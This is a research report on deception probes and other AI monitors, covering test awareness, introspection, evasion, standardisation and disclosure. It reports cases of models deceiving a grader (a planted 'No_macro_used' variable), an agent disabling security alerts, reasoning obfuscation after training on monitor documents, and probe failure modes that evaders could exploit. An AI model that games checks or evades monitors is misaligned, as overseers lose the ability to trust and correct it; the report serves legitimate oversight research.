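Most of the evidence about models' beliefs concerns tests rather than monitors. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic audited it with natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into prose. One test checks whether the model will blackmail an engineer after learning that he is going to retire it and is having an affair. In a transcript that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present, the model declined to blackmail him and never mentioned the possibility of a test in its written reasoning, but the descriptions of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

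To measure how often this happened, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from each response, generated a description for each one, and used an automated grader to check the descriptions for references to a test. They counted a transcript if at least one description referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them. A separate grader checked whether the model had mentioned a test in its text.

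The researchers applied both measures to seven evaluations of alignment and nine of capability. For comparison, they ran the method on 50 transcripts of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It flagged two (4%), both conversations about designing evaluations. Measured recognition exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and the model never mentioned a test in seven of those 10. Spoken recognition exceeded 5% only on the blackmail test.

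Rates just above 5% deserve caution, because counting a transcript on the strength of any one of 50 descriptions magnifies small errors. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, independently each time, the share of transcripts wrongly counted would be

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049,

or about 5%. Some evaluations were well clear of this. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, the rate was 26%, according to the blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that the descriptions get general themes right about 64% of the time and specific details only 24% of the time. But recognising a test is a theme, and the measure moved as it should when the researchers interfered. Pushing the activations towards "this is a test" raised it on all six evaluations they tried. Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to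 make them more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged, though several of the differences were within noise.

The method also missed cases. On the blackmail test, it found less recognition of the test than the model expressed in words, probably because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response several thousand tokens long. Even for tokens right beside an explicit mention of a test, the descriptions often didn't mention one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the figures to compare evaluations, not as the probability that the model believes it is in a test.

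This is mostly good news for a defender, because the activations revealed something the text did not, and the model did nothing detectable to hide it from the auditors. However, the model had no obvious reason to try, so the audit provides evidence of awareness but little evidence about whether a model could hide that awareness.

Believing one is being tested is also different from believing a probe is running. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI says that each generation of its models is better at spotting tests, from clues such as inconsistent replies from simulated tools or obstacles that look planted. A probe leaves no such clues, because it reads the activations without changing them or adding anything to the conversation. A model could suspect a probe only because of its training data or its prompt, so publication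 probably matters more to its beliefs about probes than to its beliefs about tests. But without such clues, the model also could not tell a monitored conversation from an unmonitored one, and would have to behave as though every conversation were monitored.

### What models do when they suspect a check

Models that suspect a test often behave better. The Decoder describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, in which researchers edited the models' written reasoning. Covert misbehaviour rose when they removed references to being in a test and fell when they added some. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a similar result from editing a model's activations. According to the research digest *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, the researchers removed 28 directions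 associated with test awareness. The rate at which the model said it recognised the test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none.

So learning about monitors might deter a model from misbehaving instead of prompting it to evade them. If a model behaved well because it believed that a probe was always running, this safety would be fragile, since the good behaviour would last only as long as the belief did.

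There is also evidence of models trying to mislead a check. In one training transcript, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros. It used one anyway and put a variable called No_macro_used, set to "True", at the top of its script. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of its activations presented the variable as a trick to mislead a grader, while its written output contained no such reasoning. If that reading is right, the model had something like a motive to deceive an overseer. But it represented an overseer that would read its code, and the motive was visible in its activations.

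Telling a model how its answer will be scored can change the answer. In a small experiment, researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number after a system prompt saying that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though it always gave an odd number without that prompt. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation and converted the edit back into a change in the activations, after which the model gave many more odd numbers. They call the model's behaviour on this prompt brittle, so the result supports only limited conclusions, but it shows how information about scoring could affect an answer without being mentioned in the text.

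OpenAI gave an example of oversight failing without any motive to evade it. According to Infobae, a user told one of the company's agents not to send messages on Slack, and the agent turned off security alerts because it misread the instruction as covering them too.

A study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, discussed in the same OpenAI publication, suggests that suspecting a test is not enough to pass it. They compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respected warnings and in similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The models mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, against 4.6% to 23.5% in real use. Yet they did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. This seems to be because they often guessed wrongly about what the test measured. They succeeded in 61.3% of the attempts in which they identified its aim correctly,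 but in only 22.8% of those in which they thought it tested resistance to malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only roughly.

This somewhat supports keeping a monitor's details secret. A model that knows it is being monitored but not what the monitor detects may change the wrong thing. However, it is easy to guess what a deception probe detects, and a model that guessed correctly would still have to find a way to change its activations.

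### Noticing a change in one's own activations

Models have limited access to their own workings. Li, Xiong and their colleagues cite research on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model combines several internal mechanisms to get the right answer, including one that estimates that the sum is near 92. When researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described steps that did not match those mechanisms.

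*Concept injection* is a more systematic test of self-access. A researcher records the activations a_c on prompts about a concept, such as bread, and the activations a₀ on neutral prompts, and takes the difference, v_c = a_c − a₀. While the model processes a new conversation, the researcher adds this vector to its activation h at a chosen layer,

h′ = h + αv_c,

where α sets the strength, and asks the model whether it notices anything. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the original experiment on Anthropic's Claude models. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time with almost no false positives, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026).

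Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They told each model that a researcher would inject a "thought" on half of the trials, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its intelligible answers at the best layer and 3.6% at the worst, while Llama reported one in 31.7% and 4.3%. Qwen named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time, and Llama at most 12.9%.

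Neither model reported an injection when there had been none, but there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so the true false-alarm rates could be as high as about 10% for Qwen and 6% for Llama.

An injection may also just make a model more inclined to say yes. Lederman and Mahowald tested this by asking Qwen similar questions whose answer was clearly no. At many layers, it reported an injection in another model as often as in itself. Even at one of the better layers, it said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% of its coherent answers it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. But at the better layers it reported injections in itself more often than it said yes to these other questions, so it does seem to detect some injections.

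When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but cannot identify it, and then guess. In another experiment, they put the concept's name into the model's earlier reply. For Qwen, this raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by at most 11.4, which suggests that the two depend on different processes.

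A model that can tell only that something is odd has very little information it could use to evade a deception probe. A probe also gives the model nothing odd to notice, because the probe copies the activations without changing them, whereas injection adds a large artificial disturbance.

A model might also detect a disturbance in its activations and report it accurately without any means of undoing it, because it computes its layers in order. The activation at layer 20 depends on lower layers, for the current token and earlier ones. If the model detects the disturbance at layer 50, it has already computed layer 20 for that token. The detection can affect layer 20 only at a later token, through the words the model has written in the meantime.

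Information can improve a model's access to its own internal states, at least as measured by its reports. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model a document arguing that AI systems can introspect. Its rate of detecting injected concepts rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%. Among these studies, this is the clearest sign that reading about an ability can change how a model performs. However, the improvement was in reporting. Activations in the middle layers had registered the injections even when the model's output denied them, and the final layers weakened the signal. Lederman and Mahowald saw the same in their models. The document may only have led the model to report what it had already detected.

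### Control over activations

The most direct evidence on whether models can control their own activations comes from Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025). In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, they found that models could report, and partly shift, their activations along some directions, but these made up only a small part of the activation space. Control was much weaker when the models could not choose their own words, so much of it came from what they wrote.

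Labelled examples gave their models some information about where particular texts fell along the direction. That is closer to seeing a monitor's scores than to reading a description of its design. *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* also relied on feedback, as its title indicates. Neither result shows that a model could do the same with only a published design.

The results are only partly reassuring, because control tended to be stronger in larger models, and the largest one studied had about 70 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026 probably have. Li and colleagues recommend that monitors rely on directions that models control poorly. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, lists several more reassuring findings, including that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 could not tell how long its own reasoning was.

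### How control of written reasoning has changed

Researchers have measured models' control over their written reasoning much more thoroughly than control over their activations. Those measurements serve only as a comparison, because text is probably easier to control. Models learn to produce text and can read back what they have written, whereas nothing feeds their activations back to them in a readable form.

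In March 2026, models' control over their reasoning still looked very weak. Researchers at OpenAI and three universities published CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks that tell a model to follow some rule in its reasoning, such as answering a question about genetics without writing the word "chromosome". The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports success rates between 0.1% and 36.1%, with most models below 10%. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* gives the highest rate as 15.4%. On either figure, the models did far better when the same sort of rule applied to their final answers, succeeding between 37.8% and 69.3% of the time. One model, told to avoid the word "XOR" in its reasoning, wrote it, noticed the mistake, and used it four more times.

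Telling the models that someone was reading their reasoning made little difference, raising their scores by at most four percentage points. That direct statement is stronger information than a paper somewhere in the training data would provide.

This changed within months. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, had a success rate of 60.9% on reasoning between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. The rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 Thinking were 16.1% and 1.7%. When OpenAI's testers told Astra that they were monitoring its reasoning, it sometimes wrote much less of it.

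The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found the same trend in its own testing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, gives more detail. Newer models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures for how often it happens in ordinary use. Astra also solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing any working, whereas the previous best was about 6 minutes.

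These results show that a measurement of what a model can't do can be out of date within six months, though they don't show that models have gained any control over their activations. A developer therefore shouldn't base a safety case on the weak control that Li and colleagues found in 2025. Internal-state monitors also become more useful if a model can do 40 minutes' worth of mathematics without writing anything down, because that work takes place in the activations, where a probe might detect it.

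### Evading a monitor and still doing the task

Little research measures how much a model would impair its own performance by disguising its activations. The impairment should depend on whether the monitor detects something the behaviour relies on. Suppose a model keeps track of what its listener wrongly believes so that it can lie consistently, and a probe reads this record. If the model suppressed the record, it would soon contradict itself. If the probe instead detects only a formal tone that tends to accompany lying, the model could drop the tone and lie just as well. A monitor that detects something the behaviour needs is therefore safer to describe publicly than one that detects something merely correlated with it.

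Anthropic's work on the global workspace shows roughly how much of a model's ability can depend on a few directions in its activations. The researchers identified a small set of representations that a model can put into words, which carry under 10% of the variation in its activations. When they removed the ten most active of these at each token, the model could still classify text and extract answers from a passage, but it largely lost the ability to reason in several steps. This was a blunt intervention, and a model might make a more selective change. The researchers also acknowledge that well-practised bad behaviour might bypass the workspace, in which case a monitor that reads the workspace would not detect it, and the model could hide the behaviour without losing any ability.

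CoT-Control supports the same conclusion for written reasoning, since scores fell as the tasks became harder and the reasoning longer. A model that has to plan an elaborate deception is less able to control how the planning looks.

Evading a monitor also requires judging which strategies will work. In February and March 2026, METR asked Anthropic's best internal models to predict which strategies for subverting Anthropic's monitoring would succeed. The models were right 59% of the time, close to chance, while a METR researcher was right about 90% of the time. Those models predate the large improvements in control over written reasoning, and METR expected such risks to grow within months.

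### Whether describing monitors informs the models

Some researchers worry that every paper about oversight becomes training data for the models being overseen. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* takes this view and concludes that developers need to keep evaluation protocols private, as well as individual test questions. It cites two papers in which researchers trained open models on documents about oversight and compared them with control models.

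*Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer* used documents that described common features of safety evaluations without including any test questions. One model's rate of harmful actions on a test of agents fell from 56.3% to 3.2%, and the change persisted in responses that never mentioned a test. Descriptive knowledge alone had changed the model's behaviour, but it is unclear whether the model was gaming the tests or had become more cautious in general, because it also refused more harmless requests (12.3%, up from 4.5%). The other paper, *Training on Documents About Monitoring Leads to CoT Obfuscation*, found that models trained on documents about a monitor of written reasoning evaded it more often than the controls did.

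Both papers used documents far more concentrated than anything in ordinary training data. According to the digest, the near-term effect will probably be modest. In the monitoring paper, the effect collapsed when the documents made up only 10% of the training mixture.

One reply to this worry is that a capable model would assume it is being monitored anyway. Probes have been in the research literature for years, companies announce that they use them, and a model that can recognise a staged blackmail scenario could presumably work out that its developer has other ways of checking on it. On this view, the model would learn almost nothing from one more paper.

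How much it adds depends on where the model starts. Let k be the probability that a model expects an internal-state monitor, and q the probability that it then meets every other condition for evasion. The chance of deliberate evasion is kq, so if publication raises k from k₀ to k₁, it adds

(k₁ − k₀)q.

If q were 0.01, a value invented for illustration, publication would add 0.15 percentage points to the risk by raising k from 0.8 to 0.95, or 0.85 points by raising it from 0.1 to 0.95. The reply is, in effect, that k₀ is already high, which is plausible for the largest models but less so for small ones.

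The reply is weaker for details, because a model may assume that some monitor exists without being able to infer which layer it reads or which examples were used to build it. Those details would matter if they raised q by helping the model control the right activations. Work on concept injection doesn't suggest that current models could use such information, since they usually can't name a concept that has been injected into their activations. But later models may be more capable, and they could learn from the same published papers. Filtering the most specific documents out of the training data would help, but a model could still find them on the web during a task.

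### The comparison that would isolate knowledge

An experiment could test the effect of knowledge more directly. A researcher would train two copies of one model on different documents and apply the same deception probe to both. One set of documents would describe the probe. The other would describe an unrelated safeguard but match the first in length, style and amount of text about deception, since a difference in that amount might itself shift the activations the probe reads. Neither copy would be trained on the probe's score, which would rule out training pressure.

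The researcher would then give both copies tasks on which they sometimes deceive, confirm each case without using the probe, and compare the share of cases the original probe catches in each copy at the same false-alarm rate. Suppose it caught 80% before training, 74% in the control copy and 60% in the informed one. Ordinary drift would account for 6 points of the fall, and the content of the documents for the other 14. With 200 confirmed cases from each copy, the standard error of that 14-point difference is about 4.7 points, so sampling error would rarely produce a gap that large. The researcher would still need to repeat the training several times, because Wong and colleagues found that changing only the order of the problems could alter how well a probe held up.

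A gap of this kind would show that the documents caused evasion, but not that the evasion was deliberate. To test whether it was, the researcher could tell each copy before a task that the probe was on or that it was off. If the probe missed more cases only in the informed copy, and only when that copy had been told the probe was on, the extra misses would depend on the model's belief about the monitor. Running the same fixed texts through both copies would show whether the informed copy's activations had changed or whether it had chosen to deceive in ways that the probe was always bad at catching.

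None of the following studies measured whether a description alone makes an internal-state monitor miss more. *Training on Documents About Monitoring Leads to CoT Obfuscation* comes close, but its monitor read written reasoning, which models can control more than their internal states. Its main results also came from documents that explained how to avoid the monitor, which a paper describing a probe might not do. Li and colleagues studied activations but gave their models labelled examples. Lederman and Mahowald tested what models can detect rather than what they can change.

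## What changes when many models are inspected by the same method

The argument for secrecy starts from the premise that people who inspect models converge on a few published methods. A method is *standardised* if many developers or auditors apply it in much the same form, and *published* if outsiders can read about it. It can have either property without the other. A government institute could run the same confidential probes on every model that companies submitted, which would make its method standardised but not published. A newly published probe design may have no users except its inventors.

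If many developers rely on one method, a single fault in it affects all their models, even when nobody has noticed the fault. Keeping the method confidential makes the fault harder for outsiders to find but doesn't reduce the number of models affected. Developers can reduce that number only by using different methods.

### How similar the methods are

Many models do seem to be inspected with the same general type of monitor. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, calls linear probes the dominant approach to detecting deception from a model's activations. More elaborate designs often build on one another. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, describe how researchers introduced a family of probes in 2025 that learn which tokens to weight most heavily, and how Google DeepMind later adapted them for long inputs.

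Even the choice of layer can follow a convention. Anthropic's released natural language autoencoders read layer 53 of 80 in Llama 70B and layer 41 of 62 in Gemma 27B. Both layers are about two-thirds of the way through the model, so anyone who knew one could have guessed the other.

Auditors who follow the same convention about which layer to read could all miss the same thing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the systems that score models' answers, and to hide this. An autoencoder just before the middle layer produced descriptions that mentioned this general motive. Descriptions from autoencoders two-thirds of the way up often mentioned particular biases but not the motive behind them. Llama and Gemma may not have the same gap at that depth.

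Similar training data may matter more than similar probe designs. Kumar writes that all existing benchmarks for deception probes produce their deceptive examples by instructing a model to deceive. A probe trained on such examples may learn to recognise the instruction, and changing the probe's architecture won't fix this problem.

### What developers lose and gain from a standard

Suppose ten developers each use a monitor, and any given method has a 10% chance of being blind to some kind of deception. If they all use the same method, there is a 10% chance that all ten are blind to it and a 90% chance that none are. If they use ten unrelated methods, the average number of blind monitors is still one. But the chance that all ten are blind falls to one in ten billion, and the chance that at least one is blind rises to

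1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

Whether a shared monitoring method is safer than a variety of methods depends on the danger. An outside user who wants forbidden help needs only one model whose monitor misses the request, so variety among developers improves that user's odds. A shared method is worse if the danger is that many companies' agents misbehave at once and nobody notices. It also gives people more reason to search for faults, because anyone who finds a fault in one company's monitor can exploit it in the others.

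Ten unrelated methods may be hard to find. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns software security, describes an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which five coding agents, running 23 models, wrote 48 versions of the same program in three languages. The versions still shared substantial failures. Developers who ask coding agents to design their monitors might likewise get less variety than they expect.

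A standard test also gives developers a reason to select models that pass it, which makes a pass weaker evidence, as with any reserved monitor. When customers or regulators require everyone to pass the same test, every developer has this incentive, even if the test is confidential.

Standard tests make results comparable. If two companies each report that their monitor catches 90% of deception, the figures are hard to compare when the companies used different examples and tolerated different false-alarm rates. A common test also lets one group check another's conclusions. Cooney and colleagues found probes ineffective at detecting whether a model was lying about a hidden goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues returned to the same setting with more varied training data and more expressive probes, and reached an AUROC of up to 0.997.

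Developers could get some of these benefits without using the same monitors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes AI Assurance Levels that would standardise what different audits can and cannot conclude. It recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier AI and the next as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Auditors could then use different probes and still report their conclusions in the same terms. The test examples would also need to vary, because otherwise every auditor might certify a monitor that detects only one kind of lie.

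### Deception probes under eight changes of style

Kumar's study, published in May 2026, shows that a method can score very well on a common test and still fail outside it. The study used four open Gemma 3 models of 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once when instructed to answer honestly and once when instructed to answer falsely. A linear probe on the last token of the answer separated the two sets of answers almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 on every model.

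The models then gave 200 honest and 200 false answers in each of eight styles: pirate, Shakespearean, childlike, formal academic, slang, robotic, poetic and sarcastic. The average AUROC fell to 0.652 for the smallest model, 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model, 0.609 for the 12-billion-parameter model and 0.485, no better than guessing, for the largest. Kumar suggests that the probes had learned superficial differences between the honest and false answers. Larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, so the new styles removed more of those differences.

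Kumar then trained new probes for two of the models on the original answers plus four of the styles (pirate, formal, robotic and poetic), and tested them on the other four. The table gives the average AUROC on those four test styles in both experiments.

| Probe | 4 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no style training | 0.778 | 0.485 |
| Second experiment, no style training | 0.916 | 0.921 |
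| Second experiment, trained on four other styles | 0.979 | 0.983 |

Training on some styles clearly helped with styles the probe had never encountered. Sarcasm remained the hardest, at about 0.93 for both models. But these figures don't support Kumar's conclusion that narrow training data entirely explain the largest model's collapse. Most of its recovery, from 0.485 to 0.921, came before any training on styles. Kumar attributes that difference to the layer, because the second experiment read layer 34 instead of layer 27. The smaller model's probe also did better the second time before any training on styles, so something else may have helped it too.

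The two layers were almost indistinguishable on the original answers, so a standard that specified layer 27 would have passed the usual test. It would then have failed in all eight styles for everyone who adopted it.

Kumar also checked what the probes were detecting. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model had given the right answer despite the instruction to lie. The probes scored these as highly as the real lies, so they seem to detect that a model has been told to deceive rather than that its answer is false. That could be useful, but nobody has shown that it extends to a model that deceives without being told to.

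Other open tests have found related faults. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that earlier deception probes often flag harmless fiction and role-play. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that detection methods often fail when applied to a different type of lie, particularly when the transcript contains no sign of the lie. In Kumar's largest model, a probe trained on false factual answers had an AUROC of 0.147 on statements that contradicted the model's own beliefs, meaning it usually ranked honest statements as more deceptive than these.

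### What probes add to monitors that read text

A developer that already uses a language model to read transcripts needs to know how much a probe would add. In *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (2025), Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim proposed measuring this by comparing monitors that could use a probe's score for each token with monitors that had no access to the activations. They called the improvements from existing probes "weak but encouraging".

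Hollinsworth and colleagues published stronger results in October 2026. They assembled and released FIBS, a dataset of 163,016 labelled transcripts from 28 families of examples. They tested their probes on agents secretly pursuing a second task alongside the user's. After each action, the researchers added a question about whether the agent had done anything the user had not requested, and compared the probes' scores for the answers "No" and "Yes".

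On the SHADE-Arena agent tasks, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best language model that read the agent's actions without its reasoning. On BashArena, another set of agent tasks, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. These margins are small, and the BashArena probes had an advantage because the added question asked directly about a hidden side task, since vaguer questions caused false alarms in long transcripts. But even a tie would have been useful, because probes take much less compute to run.

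In another of their experiments, two models denied having the same hidden goal, in transcripts with the same structure and with the reasoning removed. The denial was true for one model and a lie for the other. No reader could have told which was which from the text, but a probe separated the two sets of activations with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies while flagging 3% of the honest denials.

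FIBS could become a standard, since its creators encourage others to use and extend it. Probes trained on it would then share its gaps. Only 5.5% of the transcripts contain any written reasoning, and most of the situations are artificial. The estimated rate of wrong labels is low, at 0.74%, but the estimate relies on the judgement of a single model, Claude Fable 5. The public release at least lets outsiders look for errors that model missed.

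### Faults that exist before anyone publishes them

The failures in Kumar's study did not depend on anyone knowing about the probes. A user who asked for an answer in the style of a pirate could trigger a failure by accident. A confidential probe that read the same layer and was trained on the same data would have had the same fault. Kumar gives this as one reason for publishing, and another is that developers can't fix a failure nobody has documented.

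Publication can still make things worse for a while, because some people will use the fault on purpose. Suppose it causes *a* accidental misses a week, and publication adds *d* deliberate ones. If the developer would take T₁ weeks to find and repair the fault without publication, and T₂ weeks with it, publication reduces the total number of misses when

(a + d)T₂ < aT₁.

Suppose a fault in the method causes 20 accidental misses a week, and publishing it would add 60 deliberate ones. If the fault is kept secret and goes unnoticed for 50 weeks, there will be 1,000 misses. If it is published and then repaired in five weeks, there will be 400. But if the repair takes longer than 12.5 weeks, publication does more harm than secrecy. This assumes that every miss is equally bad, although the deliberate ones may well be worse. Reporting the fault privately first would avoid many of the deliberate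 misses, provided the person who found it can reach everyone who uses the method.

When many developers use the same monitoring method, a fault in it causes accidental misses for more of them. But more of them also have to install the repair, and evaders can exploit the fault until the slowest developer has done so.

### Models that anyone can download

Reaching everyone is hardest with open models, because the companies and hobbyists who run them may have no contact with the developer or each other. They do have many published tools, including the natural language autoencoders that Anthropic released. People can try these on Neuronpedia, an open-source platform that also hosts tools for tracing and steering models' computations. Neuronpedia introduced what it describes as a standardised engine for this kind of work in August 2026, and also invites people to submit autoencoders they have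 trained.

These tools let companies monitor open models themselves. *Rogue AI agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that customers of a closed model must trust the provider to monitor its activations. The post also describes probes trained on open models, using examples of agents using tools. A probe for risky tool calls was right 90.3% of the time on GPT-OSS 20B, and another, for whether the agent needed a tool at all, was right 75.3% of the time. Small organisations can evidently build monitors of this kind, though the second would be too inaccurate for many purposes.

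Keeping a monitor's design secret protects open models much less than closed ones. Someone who wants forbidden help from an open model and has the hardware to run it can leave out the monitor, so they don't need to know its design. Publishing the design could still help someone who uses an open model through a monitored service, because they can study the same model privately.

Somebody could also alter an open model so that a popular inspection tool no longer flagged its bad behaviour, then distribute it as safe. This would mislead anyone who downloaded the model and relied only on that tool. Fitting a new monitor to the modified model would be a better check, and the published training code makes that easier.

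### How much outsiders should see, and what it would prove

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need to see inside the models they test, mainly because models increasingly recognise tests. In the study with OpenAI mentioned earlier, removing the model's written references to a test raised its rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, an experiment that evaluators can't run if they see only the model's answers.

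Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the raw chain of thought, the intermediate activations, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and the ability to train the model further. If a company reduces a model's awareness of tests by changing its activations, outside evaluators should be able to do the same. Apollo's general rule is that outsiders get whatever access the company's own evaluators relied on, unless the company can show that outsiders don't need it.

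This proposal doesn't require a company to publish its monitors. Apollo expects that sensitive tests could be run in protected, isolated environments, so an evaluator could find a probe's faults without making them public. Parity also doesn't require evaluators to use the company's methods, since access to activations would let them fit their own monitors.

Apollo evaluates models for the leading companies, so it would benefit from the access it recommends. It also claims that activations provide a signal harder to suppress through training than what a model writes. The training experiments described earlier make this claim doubtful when the monitor's score is part of the training.

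Even with full access, evaluators may struggle to persuade others that a model is misaligned. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internals will rarely be enough to justify drastic action. For example, a deception probe might give unusually high scores whenever researchers offer the model a fake chance to escape, even though the model never does anything wrong. According to the post, this probably wouldn't convince the people who would have to withdraw the model, so the case has to rest at least partly on bad behaviour that people can understand.

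Standardisation might help a little, since a probe with a long public record would be more credible than one a company built last month. But Redwood thinks that even very strong theoretical and empirical support would not be enough if people couldn't understand what was harmful about the model's action. Inspecting internals could still help investigators find an input on which the model clearly misbehaves, or support one explanation of something it has already done.

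The post mentions another use, triggering commitments that a company made in advance. For example, a company could agree to withdraw a model if its score on a certain probe exceeded a set level. Such an agreement would work best with a standard, because both sides would need to accept a fixed method beforehand. It would also give the company a strong reason to avoid a high score, so the other party would need some assurance that the company had not trained the model to avoid one.

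Neel Nanda expects less of interpretability than some of its advocates do. He doubts that reading internals or testing behaviour will let researchers be highly confident that a superintelligent system is safe. Finding evidence of deception seems more feasible to him than proving there is none, since a researcher may have missed it. He still thinks probes are worth having as one layer among several, partly because they take little enough compute to run on everything and can trigger slower checks. A probe that is no more accurate than the other monitors still adds something if it makes different mistakes.

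On this view, a standard probe is less worrying if each developer combines it with other monitors. Ten companies could use the same probe and all miss the same deception with it, while their other checks caught most cases. Using a standard probe becomes dangerous when the other checks tend to miss the same deception that the probe does.

*Loss of Oversight*, a report by the UK AI Security Institute, also recommends combining methods. In a post summarising the recommendations, lead author Jordan Taylor says developers should use varied techniques, including reading written reasoning, checking actions and probing activations. They should also avoid training on the most informative and fragile sources, and make sure these are unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the sources they do train on. The report considers methods that read internals a promising backstop, but not yet mature enough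 to compensate if other kinds of oversight deteriorate.

Researchers know little about which monitors fail together, and Taylor lists this among the most useful topics for further work. *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* offers tentative evidence that a monitor held out of training can get worse along with the one used in training. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* warns that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track the properties that oversight depends on. Repeating a standard set of measurements on each new model would help developers notice such losses, even if they all used different monitors.

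### What developers could disclose, item by item

The decision about what to publish is easier when developers consider each item separately.

| Item | Who gains from publication | What an evader gains |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Researchers who want to criticise or reproduce it; small developers who want to adopt it | A general idea of what kind of blind spot to look for |
| Threat model | Customers and regulators, who learn what the monitor does not cover | Little, if it describes only broad conditions |
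| Error rates | Anyone deciding how far to rely on the monitor | Little from overall rates; more from rates for each topic |
| Training data | Researchers who want to find wrong labels and gaps, or fit their own probes | Knowledge of the gaps; on an open model, the means to build a similar monitor |
| Fitted parameters | People running open models, who can use the monitor at once | Exact scores on an open model; very little on a closed one |
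| Threshold | Auditors checking the reported error rates | The highest score that escapes an alarm, which is useful only to someone who can obtain scores |
| Use of the score in training | Anyone judging what a low score means | Almost nothing |

Google DeepMind has published many details of the probes it developed for Gemini. Kramár and colleagues give the equations for their designs and name the threat they studied, people seeking help with cyberattacks. They also report that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defences. Stating this limit is useful, and it gives a determined attacker little information that the wider literature doesn't already suggest.

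The probe Google DeepMind selected raised false alarms on 0.7% of short, ordinary prompts and missed about 2% to 42% of attacks, depending on the type. An overall miss rate would have hidden that range from customers, while a very detailed breakdown could guide attackers. Google DeepMind published the rates for broad types of attack, which seems a reasonable compromise. A developer with more specific results could share them with evaluators in confidence.

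The paper describes the training and test data in some detail. Part of the data came from real users' prompts, with personal information removed. Privacy is therefore a reason not to release such data in full, regardless of what an evader might learn from it. FIBS draws mostly on existing datasets and artificial conversations, so its creators had more freedom to release it.

Kramár and colleagues published a rule for choosing thresholds. It treats a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare and false alarms would annoy many legitimate users. Outsiders can use the rule to judge and dispute the developers' priorities without knowing the resulting threshold.

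Published figures can also describe the wrong stage of a monitoring system. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* examines how companies check transcripts of agents they run internally. These monitors read text, but probes could have the same problem. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag artificial attack transcripts, but not how many of those transcripts reach a human reviewer. If monitors flagged 90% and a later filter kept 70% of those, reviewers would see only 63% of the attacks. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees flagged independently, which proves little if employees notice only obvious cases. GovAI knew of no other company that had published anything about this kind of monitoring. It recommends that companies report what share of their models' outputs they monitor and what share of test attacks reaches human review.

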